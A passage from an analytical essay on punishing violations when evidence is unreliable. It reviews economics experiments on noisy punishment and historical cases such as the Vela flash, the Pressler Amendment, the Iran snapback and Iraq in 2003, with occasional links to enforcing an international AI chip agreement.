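Punishing on unreliable evidence left players worse off. With accurate reports, players who could punish each other earned an average of 36.7 tokens per round. When half the reports were wrong, they earned 31.2, compared with 35.3 for players who had equally poor reports but could not punish. Those who could punish could also have earned 35.3 by choosing not to.

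Players who had contributed less than average tended to contribute more after a punishment, while those who had contributed at least the average tended to contribute less. These reactions were not clearly weaker when reports were unreliable, so cooperative players apparently did not excuse a punishment as an honest mistake. The models in the earlier sections leave out this resentment, which would make wrongful retaliation more harmful.

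These results weaken the case for discretion, since the players had complete discretion and still punished on poor evidence. But the results support a different rule from Schelling's. Grechenig and colleagues recommend high standards of proof, which would bind a defender not to punish on weak evidence. Punishing an innocent player in the game cost no more than punishing a selfish one, whereas a government that punished the wrong state could face counter-retaliation, so it might be more careful than these players.

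People who judge a dispute from outside may also be more careful. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, studied a game in which one player could take money from another and a third person decided whether to punish. The quality of the evidence affected whether the third person punished, but the amount of harm and the size of the penalty did not. Potential takers responded strongly to the expected chance of punishment but not to the size of the penalty. If governments are similar, a defender with poor evidence cannot make up for it just by threatening a larger penalty.

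### Mild and severe punishment

In one longer game, however, the size of the penalty mattered greatly. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, had 339 students in Sydney play in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a player either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which paid ten tokens to each member of the group. In half of the versions, every contribution had a 10% chance of appearing in the public record as a refusal. Refusals always appeared correctly, so the only possible error was a false alarm.

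The researchers also varied the punishment. Depending on the version of the experiment, players could not punish, could pay one token to take three from someone, or could pay one token to take six. The table shows average results per player per round. The two middle columns of figures are calculated from the contributions and final earnings that Ambrus and Greiner report.

| Public record | Punishment | Share contributing | Earnings before punishment | Lost to punishment | Final earnings |
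|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 28% | 22.80 | 0 | 22.80 |
| Accurate | Regular | 62% | 26.20 | 2.54 | 23.66 |
| Accurate | Strong | 88% | 28.81 | 3.36 | 25.45 |
| 10% errors | None | 20% | 22.02 | 0 | 22.02 |
| 10% errors | Regular | 48% | 24.80 | 5.70 | 19.10 |
| 10% errors | Strong | 80% | 28.02 | 4.54 | 23.48 |

When the record was accurate, stronger punishment led to higher earnings. When it contained errors, regular punishment more than doubled the share of players who contributed, but the players lost more to punishment than they gained from the extra contributions. Strong punishment increased contributions enough to roughly offset the losses it caused.

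The evidence for the middle result is mixed. A regression confirms that regular punishment lowered earnings when the record contained errors, but a simpler comparison of group averages does not (p = 0.319). The advantage of strong over regular punishment is clearer (p = 0.033). Earnings stabilized in the second half of the game, so the losses from regular punishment were not due only to early learning.

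A moderate penalty, which a defender might naturally choose when the evidence is doubtful, produced the worst result in this game because it was too weak to secure cooperation and players kept using it. Grechenig and colleagues also conclude that intermediate sanctions are probably a mistake, although they did not vary the severity of punishment. But the strong penalty was not clearly better than no punishment, and it would be harder to justify if a single mistake could start a war.

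In the game, successful deterrence also made accusations less reliable. The share of recorded refusals that were really contributions rose from about 8% with regular punishment to about 29% with strong punishment, because more people contributed. In the models, a defender with discretion becomes more reluctant to punish as accusations become less reliable. The players spent an average of 1.7 tokens on punishing each recorded refusal with strong punishment, compared with 2.2 with regular punishment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

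Enough players were willing to pay to punish others that the threat remained credible without a binding rule. Anger or a sense of fairness may have made up for the lack of commitment. It is hard to know whether ministers who had to give up chip sales would be as persistent.

### Punishing the innocent and missing the guilty

Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory that punishing the innocent and acquitting the guilty weaken deterrence equally. Players in Milan decided whether to steal €10 from a partner. A computer then fined some of them €10, but thieves kept what they had stolen. Each player knew the error rates in advance. The fines resemble a binding rule because nobody could decide to be lenient after the theft.

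When fines were applied without error, a thief gained €10 from stealing and lost €10 to the fine, and 29.2% of the 48 players in the first study stole. When half of all thieves escaped the fine, 81.3% stole. When every thief was fined but half of the honest players were too, 86.5% stole. Both kinds of error made stealing worth €5 more on average than not stealing, and most players responded to that incentive.

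A second study, with 144 new players who each made one decision, found a larger gap between the two errors. It also varied how much money players started with.

| Error | Starting money | Honest player ends with | Thief ends with | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of thieves escape | €10 | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75.0% |
| Half of honest players pay | €10 | €0 or €10 | €10 | 91.7% |
| Half of thieves escape | €0 | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94.4% |
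| Half of honest players pay | €20 | €10 or €20 | €20 | 77.8% |

Stealing was most common when honesty could leave a player with nothing, whichever error was involved. In the second row, honest players ran that risk, while stealing guaranteed them €10. Punishing the innocent seems to do more damage in the first two rows, but the pattern reverses in the last two. Once Rizzolli and Stanca accounted for the risk of ending up with nothing, they found no difference between the two errors. They found no sign that players also resented wrongful fines as such, although players did not learn the results of their choices until the experiment ended.

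This supports the models' basic deterrence condition, at least for people who know the error rates. It also suggests that false alarms weaken deterrence most when an innocent suspect cannot withstand the penalty. A country that depended entirely on imported chips might see little reason to comply with an AI agreement if it could easily lose them all to a mistaken penalty. We don't know whether governments think about risk as these students did.

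### Waiting for a second offence

A defender can also reduce wrongful retaliation by ignoring a first offence. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied this with 384 people at Harvard, who played in pairs. In each round, a player could cooperate, by paying to give the partner a larger benefit, or defect, by giving nothing. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted about eight rounds on average.

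In most versions, the computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players saw what their partner had done but could not tell whether the partner had meant to do it. The harm was therefore real and only the intention was in doubt, as when a company breaks an AI agreement without its government's knowledge.

After a partner's first defection, players continued to cooperate 63–77% of the time in the versions where sustained cooperation was a stable outcome. In comparable games without errors, they did so only 13–42% of the time. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt once. The most common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three defections, and such strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

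Waiting helps a player avoid punishing a partner who always intends to cooperate. Over eight rounds, the computer has about a 66% chance of reversing at least one of that partner's choices, so a player who punished every defection would probably punish an innocent partner. The chance of two reversals in a row is only about 10%.

But someone who knows that a single defection will go unpunished can defect every other round. Fudenberg and colleagues included this strategy in their analysis because it exploits a partner who punishes only after two defections in a row. A rule that counted offences over a longer period would be harder to exploit, but it would also punish more innocent mistakes.

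Players could be this patient because one defection cost the partner at most eight points, or about 27 cents. If a single violation could do irreversible damage, waiting for another would be much riskier. A defender might still wait after minor violations, such as a late declaration of a chip shipment. It could write this leniency into a binding rule instead of deciding case by case.

Patience also had limits when errors were common. In the version where cooperation paid best, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one choice in 16, and 59% when it reversed one in eight.

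### Who decides on punishment

None of these experiments compares a binding rule with discretion in the same uncertain situation. The theft game had something like a binding rule, and the players in Bonn and Sydney had discretion, but the games differ too much to compare their results directly.

Some experiments have instead changed who decides whom to punish. Fischer et al. (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, centralised the power to punish in groups with unreliable information. This ended perverse punishment but did not increase cooperation. Researchers often see centralised punishment as a form of commitment, but a central authority may still decide case by case.

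Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that groups that punished by majority vote cooperated more and earned more than groups whose members punished each other individually, whether or not the information was accurate. This supports requiring several votes before a coalition punishes anyone, though here too the voters could decide each case as they liked.

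An experimenter could use the North Korean example as a direct test, letting half of the defenders decide freely and requiring the others to punish after 68% of signals. In the model, this rule stops the attacks but increases wrongful retaliation. If defenders with discretion punished as readily as the players in Bonn, suspects might attack less than the model predicts even without a rule. The rule would then prevent fewer attacks and might even reduce wrongful retaliation by limiting how often defenders could punish.

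## What happened when laws made punishment mandatory

Some laws require a government to punish a foreign state once a specified event has happened. These laws are the closest real counterpart to the binding rules in the models, and governments have applied them when the stakes were high. In the models the signal arrives automatically, but under these laws someone has to declare officially that the event took place.

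This suggests the hypothesis that officials keep their discretion under a mandatory penalty because they can delay or decline to make the finding of fact that triggers it. If so, penalties should follow quickly when nobody can dispute the facts, but come late or never when the facts leave room for doubt and the punishment would hurt the officials' own side. It would count against the hypothesis if officials promptly made findings they disliked, or if most of the delay came after the finding.

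### The Vela flash of 1979

On the night of 22 September 1979, one of the Vela satellites that the United States used to spot nuclear tests detected a double flash, the pattern that a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces. US intelligence placed it somewhere in the South Atlantic area, according to *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016). The National Security Archive (2006) describes a 3,000-mile search area that also included part of the Indian Ocean.

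US law already penalized nuclear tests. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 was then section 670(b) of the Foreign Assistance Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* (1999). Together with the Symington Amendment of 1976, it banned all US military and economic aid to any country that tested a nuclear device or that acquired or transferred technology for enriching or reprocessing nuclear material, according to The Friday Times' *The Nuclear Gospel According to Larry Pressler*.

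To apply the ban, officials had to establish that a bomb had exploded and whose it was. They never agreed that one had exploded. In October 1979 a panel of scientists sponsored by the CIA concluded that the flash was likely a nuclear test. A larger White House panel then called a test unlikely. The main alternative explanation was that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite. When more evidence emerged in 1980, a senior intelligence official dismissed the White House study as a "whitewash" influenced by politics, according to History News Network.

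The National Security Council also asked for a study of who was responsible, assuming the event was a nuclear explosion. The Wilson Center Digital Archive lists the possibilities the study considered: South Africa, Israel, India, Pakistan, a joint test, an accident, and a secret Soviet test. The archive's entry for *US Interagency Intelligence Memorandum, 'The 22 September 1979 Event'* says the memorandum concluded that the event was a nuclear explosion. If this is the same study, which seems likely, the entry presents the study's assumption as its conclusion.

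The penalty would have varied greatly with the culprit. South Africa had little American aid to lose, and Pakistan had already lost its aid that April. Israel depended heavily on American aid and had signed a peace treaty with Egypt, brokered by the United States, six months earlier. If President Carter had found that Israel had tested a bomb, the law would have required him to end aid to one of the treaty's two parties. He made no such finding, and no country lost aid over the flash.

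This is what the hypothesis predicts, but it isn't proof. "Political considerations" could mean many things besides the Glenn Amendment, and the scientists had real reasons to disagree. Later research has strengthened the case for a detonation of some kind. *The Vela Incident*, an article on Space.com, singles out a 2017 study by Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer, who drew on declassified documents and on research into dust impacts that officials in 1979 did not have.

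The same administration had made an unwelcome finding in April 1979, when it used the Symington Amendment to cut off aid to Pakistan because of intelligence reports about an enrichment plant at Kahuta. So secret evidence did not always stop officials from reaching a conclusion. But this finding was less damaging than it would have been after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, when Pakistan mattered more to American policy.

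### Pakistan's yearly certificate

Under the Glenn Amendment, aid to Pakistan continued if the president said nothing. The Pressler Amendment, which President Reagan signed on 8 August 1985, reversed that default. According to its text in the extract from Penguin India, Pakistan could receive no aid or military equipment in a given fiscal year unless the president certified in writing that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would possess one.

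Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* calls the first certification factual and the second "judgemental", and argues that the amendment really favoured continued aid. Even the factual certification left room for interpretation, because officials could argue that a country with all the parts of a bomb did not possess a device until it had assembled them.

The evidence of a weapons programme was strong well before the law existed. By early summer 1981, State Department intelligence judged that Pakistan was probably able to produce a workable device, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. But the United States was sending aid to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan and did not want to lose Pakistan's cooperation. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes an internal debate over whether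 to enforce "red lines" on Pakistan's nuclear activities.

Presidents signed the certificate every year from 1985 to 1989. A newspaper clipping in the CIA's files, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, reports that Reagan signed it in one of those years even though intelligence showed dramatic recent progress towards a weapon. A spokesman said the administration had "serious concerns" and that the certificate did not imply approval of the programme.

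The conflict sharpened in 1987, when American authorities uncovered an attempt to smuggle material to Pakistan's nuclear programme. Kenneth Adelman, who led the US arms control agency, believed that Pakistan had already crossed a red line on uranium enrichment. According to summaries of his memos in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he argued that presidential credibility would suffer further unless the United States cut off aid under another law, the Solarz Amendment. But the secretary of state, George Shultz, recommended that the government "now certify" that Pakistan had no device (archive summary of Adelman 1987, *Certification on Pakistan*). Reagan certified again that December. The National Security Archive concludes that his White House used loopholes in the law to avoid enforcing sanctions.

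President Bush's certificate of 5 October 1989 shows how little the law required of a president who wanted to continue aid. The operative part of his *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* is a single sentence that repeats the statute's wording and cites no evidence.

A year later Bush did not sign the certification, and the ban took effect. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) says that he was unable to. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so Pakistan's help was less valuable. But Bush had certified once since their withdrawal, so the evidence may also have become too strong to deny.

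The ban stopped the United States from delivering 28 F-16 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had ordered. Senator Pressler told the Senate in June 1995 that they were still undelivered (Congressional Record, 1995). Later that year Congress exempted most economic aid from the ban.

In the formal models, the defender's choice of rule does not affect how accurate its signals are. In the Pakistani case, however, the penalty gave American officials a reason to keep the signal weak. They feared that if Pakistan told them the truth about its programme, they could no longer certify, and the Wilson Center says that they helped to obscure Pakistan's activities to preserve the aid. A penalty that the defender wants to avoid imposing may therefore leave it with worse evidence than it would have had without a rule.

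### The open tests of 1998

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan said it carried out five tests on 28 May, and it conducted another on 30 May. In *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, a report for Congress, Cronin, Medalia and Rennack (1998) say that the Indian tests appear to have taken American intelligence completely by surprise. But both countries announced their tests, so no one had to work out who was responsible.

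The Glenn Amendment was still in force, now as section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act. President Clinton announced sanctions on India on 13 May, two days after the first test. They covered arms sales, aid, bank loans to the government and American support for loans from international lenders.

The penalty was fast and certain, but it did not stop Pakistan, which tested 15 days after Clinton's announcement. Pakistan could see that the United States would punish even a much larger country for testing. Because of its rivalry with India, Pakistan presumably had more to gain from testing than to lose from sanctions. The Pressler Amendment had also already cut off much of its American aid, so the United States had less left to withhold.

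Congress and the president soon weakened the sanctions. On 14 July, two months after they began, a new law exempted the financing of food and farm exports for a year, presumably to protect American farmers. In October Congress let the president waive most of the other sanctions on both countries for a year, though not the military ones. Clinton used this power on 7 November. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress made the authority permanent in October 1999 and extended it to military sanctions. President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help.

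In the weeks after the tests, members of both parties demanded that the law take effect at once. The Arms Control Association describes the following months as a retreat. Congress replaced the mandatory penalty with one that the president could waive, and it attached no penalty to using this override. Other governments could reasonably conclude that the next set of mandatory sanctions might also last about six months.

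### Russia and the Salisbury poisoning

A former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter Yulia were poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. Both survived, but a woman later died from exposure to the agent. Later in March, the United States expelled 60 Russian officials and closed Russia's consulate in Seattle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia, the Skripal Poisoning, and U.S. Sanctions* (2019). The American government had already blamed Russia and chosen to punish it.

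A 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons also made punishment mandatory, but only after a formal finding. According to Steptoe's *US State Department Announces New Russia Sanctions*, the president must determine that a government has used such weapons illegally, a task presidents have delegated to the secretary of state. The president has 60 days to decide after the government receives persuasive information about a possible attack. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made the finding on 6 August, five months after the poisoning.

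Careful work may explain part of the delay. Britain did not charge its two suspects, whom the prime minister identified as Russian military intelligence officers, until September. But the evidence had been strong enough for mass expulsions in March, so it is hard to see why it would have been too weak for a finding in May or June. MPR News' *U.S. to impose new sanctions on Russia for nerve agent attacks* (2018) reports that the administration was "bowing to congressional pressure" when it announced the sanctions.

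The sanctions took effect on 27 August. The law prescribed five measures, including an end to arms sales and foreign aid, but the administration waived some of them in whole or in part, as the lawyers Brown Cripps and Dykhouse note.

The law also required a second, harsher round of sanctions unless Russia gave reliable assurances within 90 days that it had stopped using chemical weapons and would not use them again, and let international inspectors check. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Chemical Weapons Use Draws More Sanctions* reports that the United States confirmed on 6 November 2018 that Russia had not met these conditions.

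Officials made the finding more or less on time, but nothing followed for nine months, which the hypothesis does not predict. The State Department announced the second round on 2 August 2019, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Government Announces Second Round of Sanctions on Russia*. It included American opposition to loans to Russia from bodies such as the World Bank, according to the department's statement, reposted by Yuma News Now. The law had a deadline, but it took political pressure to make the president act on it. The Moscow Times (2019) cites a Politico report that President Trump signed the sanctions after receiving a letter from the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

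The United States used the law against Russia again over the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020. The Congressional Research Service (2021) dates the US finding to March 2021, under a new president. The finding took more than six months, even longer than the Skripal finding, although European laboratories had identified the nerve agent within weeks.

### The Iran snapback

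In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which contains the most carefully designed automatic penalty of the five cases. The penalty deals with both problems seen so far, because it requires no official finding of fact and does not depend on anyone acting to impose it.

The resolution's full text, which the United Nations published with the record of the 2015 vote, sets out the steps:

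1. Any state in the deal can notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at the end of the 30 days.
4. If the notifying state reports within the 30 days that the issue has been resolved, the relief continues.

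Under snapback, the Security Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions relief, so a veto restores the sanctions. Russia and China can normally protect Iran by voting no, but here they would need nine votes in favour and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes snapback as a mechanism that "cannot be blocked".

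France, Germany and Britain started the process on 28 August 2025. Their UN representatives' notification (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025) relies on reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal. The deal allowed Iran 300 kg of low-enriched uranium as a gas compound. By May 2025 the agency reported 8,413 kg, about 28 times the limit. This included 409 kg enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade and in theory enough for more than nine bombs.

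On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions relief. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, four members voted in favour, nine against and two abstained, so the resolution failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months of talks failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

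The process took exactly as long as the resolution specified, but the three governments had waited a long time to begin it. According to their notification, Iran had publicly stopped keeping its commitments more than six years earlier. The governments had started the deal's separate dispute procedure in January 2020 and then spent years negotiating.

Britain, France and Germany had reason to wait. Iran had warned, as the resolution records, that it would stop honouring the deal if sanctions returned, so carrying out the threat would mean losing whatever restraint it still secured. In 2025 the three countries offered to extend the arrangement if Iran restored inspections, dealt with its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They triggered snapback seven weeks before their power to do so was due to expire on 18 October. That deadline probably explains the timing better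 than any new evidence does.

An earlier punishment may also have contributed to Iran's violations. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and the inspectors' reports detail violations only from July 2019. China overstated the case when it told the Council that American pressure had "left Iran with no choice" but to do less, since Iran could have stayed within the limits. But in Baliga and colleagues' model, a suspect has less reason to comply if it expects punishment either way.

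### The dispute over whether snapback happened

Russia, China and Iran say that the sanctions never legally returned because the three European governments had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) acknowledges that the relevant paragraph of resolution 2231 mentions only a notification and a 30-day period. Britain's ambassador told the Council that the resolution required only a notification. Britain seems to have the better argument based on the text, though the resolution does encourage the parties to use the dispute procedure first.

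Iran also accused the Europeans of bad faith. On 9 September, during the 30-day period, it had signed an agreement in Cairo to resume cooperation with the IAEA. France replied that Iran had still not disclosed where it kept about 450 kg of enriched uranium. Under the resolution, only the accusing governments could report that the issue was resolved, so they decided whether Iran had done enough.

An earlier attempt at snapback shows how much the procedure depends on other states accepting it. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, after leaving the deal. The resolution's text still named the United States as a participant, but 13 of the Council's 15 members said that its notification was invalid, according to an Iranian letter quoted by Iran International. The Council's president declined to act, and most states disregarded the attempt. In 2025 most of the Council supported the Europeans,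 and the UN put its old sanctions lists back online, as the Europeans reported in a letter published by the UN Security Council (2025). The rule had not changed, but different states invoked it and more states accepted their right to do so.

On 26 September 2025 Russia's ambassador told the Security Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia and China have since acted on that position. As of June 2026, the restored committee that oversees the sanctions had held no meetings, Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) found. The committee received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none, but each time Russia and China wrote that they did not recognise it. They also appear to have blocked an update to the sanctions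 list and the appointment of eight experts to monitor violations.

The dispute also kept Council members from agreeing on who should chair their committees. By August 2026 this deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the expert panel's mandate. The panel had never begun work because appointments need consensus (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

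The designers of snapback made the penalty take effect by default, but monitoring it still required agreement, so a failure to agree helps anyone who wants to evade the sanctions. The United States says that Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the restored arms restrictions, according to VOA, an American government broadcaster. Without a panel, no independent UN body can investigate.

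It is difficult to tell what the sanctions have achieved, because war may have outweighed any effect they had on Iran's choices. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before snapback, and began a wider war in February 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in September that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since the June 2025 strikes.

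### Where the discretion went

The table shows which official act each penalty depended on and how long it took.

| Case | Act needed before the penalty | State of the evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vela flash, 1979 | Finding that a particular country had tested | Disputed | Never happened |
| Pakistan, 1985–1990 | None; a yearly certificate held the penalty off | Secret, and increasingly strong | Five certificates before the cut-off |
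| India, 1998 | Finding that India had tested | India announced the tests | Two days |
| Russia, first round | Finding that Russia had used a chemical weapon | Strong, but Russia denied it | Five months |
| Russia, second round | Order imposing the sanctions | Officials had already made the finding | Nine months after the finding |
| Iran, 2019–2025 | Notification by one state in the deal | Public and well documented | Six years, then 30 days |

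The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing the flash of 1979 with the Indian tests of 1998, because the Glenn Amendment applied to both. No penalty followed the flash, where the evidence was disputed, whereas India announced its tests and faced a penalty within two days. The comparison is imperfect because the suspects and presidents were different, but the legal requirement was roughly the same. The declassified record on Pakistan also shows officials connecting their factual claims to the aid they wanted to protect, which timing alone cannot show.

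Other evidence suggests that the hypothesis is too narrow. In 1998 Congress and the president softened the penalty after the finding. In the second round against Russia, the finding came on time, but the president delayed the order. In Iran's case the facts were public, but governments delayed because they were reluctant to make a formal accusation. After the penalty took effect, opponents hampered its enforcement.

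All five cases better fit a broader version of the claim, that discretion moves to whatever step still needs someone's signature or vote. When the evidence is doubtful, officials can conveniently use that discretion in the finding of fact, because declining to reach a conclusion can look careful instead of lenient. When nobody can dispute the facts, officials who want to avoid or soften a penalty must act more openly, through a waiver, a late order or a decision not to accuse. That openness may be a gain in itself, since allies and legislators can see what officials are doing and object, as members of Congress did over Russia.

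A weakness of the broader version is that it is easier to satisfy, because almost any delay will count as discretion at some step. It would fail only if a government carried out a painful penalty on time at every stage. The sanctions on India came fairly close to that for about two months.

Making punishment the default helps, but how much depends on how hard the default is to reverse. Under both the Pressler Amendment and snapback, the penalty took effect unless someone acted to stop it. A president acting alone could hold off the Pressler penalty with a one-sentence statement, and two presidents did so for five years. Opponents of snapback needed a Security Council majority and the consent of every permanent member, and they failed within a month.

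### What five cases can show

Five cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Four involve American laws, all five concern weapons of mass destruction, and they are famous partly because the penalties were controversial. A case in which officials applied a mandatory sanction on time would attract less attention.

The evidence about motives is also uneven. The government has declassified internal memos about Pakistan, but for Russia and Iran, outsiders have to infer motives mainly from public statements and the timing of decisions. This evidence cannot reliably distinguish reluctance from caution or ordinary bureaucratic delay.

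A more basic problem is that violations deterred by a law leave no record. India went 24 years without a nuclear test before 1998, and the Glenn Amendment was in force for the last 21 of them. The law may have helped prevent tests, but India had already gone three years without one before the law existed, and it had other reasons for restraint. Likewise, Pakistan may have stopped short of assembling a bomb in the 1980s so that American presidents could keep certifying that it didn't have one. If so, the Pressler Amendment was restraining Pakistan in the years when the law looks most like a failure.

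These cases also provide little evidence about wrongful retaliation. In none of them did a mandatory law clearly punish an innocent government, and the known errors and delays mostly spared suspects who were probably guilty. Officials who must sign a finding may be good at protecting the innocent. The kinds of events involved may also explain the pattern, since a declared nuclear test or a stockpile measured by inspectors leaves little room for a false alarm. A false alarm was a serious possibility in only one of the five cases, the Vela flash, and the law was never applied there.

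## What happened when governments kept the decision open

Most threats between governments are not backed by a statute. A leader says some act would have serious consequences, and officials decide what those will be after the act seems to have happened. They can wait for better evidence, or respond in a way nobody planned. But no rule restrains them if they are wrongly sure of a suspect's guilt.

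### The Syrian red line

In August 2012 Syria was in the second year of a civil war, and its government had a large stock of chemical weapons. President Obama told reporters on 20 August that the red line for the United States was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized." ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) notes that this left much open. He did not say how many weapons he meant by "a whole bunch," and the only consequence he named in that sentence was that it "would change my calculus."

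In a letter to senators on 25 April 2013, the White House said that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. It added that intelligence assessments alone were not enough given the country's recent experience, presumably in Iraq. Five days later Obama said that officials did not know how, when or by whom the weapons had been used, and had no record of who had handled the samples. Even with firm proof, he said only that he would "rethink the range of options" (TheBlaze, 2013). By mid-June the agencies had high confidence that Syria was responsible, and the administration promised military support to the rebels.

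On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The US government said with high confidence that Syrian forces had fired them. It put the death toll at 1,429, though other governments' counts were much lower. UN inspectors confirmed in September that sarin had been used, but they had no mandate to say who had used it.

Obama decided on a limited strike, but on 31 August, two days after the British Parliament voted against taking part, he announced that he would first ask Congress for approval. By then, according to PolitiFact (2013), he was also presenting the red line as one the whole world had an interest in enforcing, whereas in 2012 he had spoken only of consequences for American policy.

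Congress never voted on the strike. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and on 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

Critics regard the episode as a disaster for American credibility. National Review's *The Mistake That Will Haunt Obama’s Legacy Abroad* (2015) calls the failure to follow through the one costly error that historians will surely identify. Some critics also blame that failure for Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later. The link is hard to establish because Russia had its own reasons to act and Ukraine was not an American ally.

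Obama later said he was proud of the decision. His defenders argue that the threat achieved more than the strike would have, because missiles could not safely have destroyed the stockpile. This argument is strong when applied to the chemicals Syria declared, and the deal removed most of the country's deadliest weapons. But it did not deter smaller attacks. Syria used sarin again in April 2017, killing more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun. The researchers Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend counted 336 chemical attacks during the war, most of them with chlorine, and about nine in ten came after Ghouta.

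A rule that required an immediate attack would have made this bargain harder to strike, because Obama could not have offered restraint in return. A binding rule can allow such a deal if it gives the violator time to comply, as the American law on chemical weapons did with its 90-day period.

### Iraq and the promise of no automatic trigger

In 2002, Security Council members worried about the opposite danger, that a rule would start a war. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November. It gave Iraq 30 days to declare all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and required it to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. Otherwise Iraq would face "serious consequences."

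Before the vote, several Security Council members had feared that Resolution 1441 might authorise force as soon as Iraq broke its terms. Afterwards they stressed that it did not (UN News, 2002, *Security Council members say new Iraq measure contains no automatic triggers*). The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity," and that any further breach would return to the Council for discussion. Britain's ambassador gave the same assurance in a statement published by the United Nations. China's ambassador said the text "no longer" included automaticity, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, a chapter of the British inquiry into the war. France's ambassador explained that his country had asked for a "two-stage approach" so that the Council would stay in control throughout (Levitte,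 2002, *Explanation of Vote on Resolution 1441*).

Under these assurances, the Council could decide what to do about a breach, but the United States had not agreed to be bound by its decision. The United Nations (2002) meeting record includes the American view that the resolution did not stop any member state from acting to enforce earlier UN resolutions. In the United Nations' *U.S. Explanation of Vote*, Negroponte also says that Iraq will be disarmed "one way or another."

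Inspectors returned in late November and found no stockpiles. They found missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit, and they complained that Iraq's declaration left old questions unanswered. In early March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain could not win enough support for a second resolution, and they invaded on 20 March, 132 days after the first resolution.

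In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq was wrongful retaliation on an enormous scale, and no rule required it. Iraq had failed to cooperate fully with inspectors, but it did not have the weapons that were the main public reason for the war. A strict rule might have done no better, depending on its trigger. A rule triggered by an incomplete declaration would have set off the same war, while one triggered only when inspectors found banned weapons stocks would not have led to an invasion.

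It is also unclear how much the evidence mattered to the decision. Some American officials wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for reasons beyond his weapons, so better intelligence might not have stopped them. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender that gains 0.9 from punishing a guilty suspect will punish whenever the chance of guilt exceeds 10%. A defender eager to punish needs a rule that holds it back, which is the reverse of Schelling's problem.

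### Five years of waiting over a Russian missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It set no penalty for cheating, though either side could withdraw.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials had suspected this for several years. They later explained that Russia had tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher and over a short distance from a mobile one. The treaty could allow either test alone, but together they showed that the missile was mobile and had a forbidden range. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty itself.

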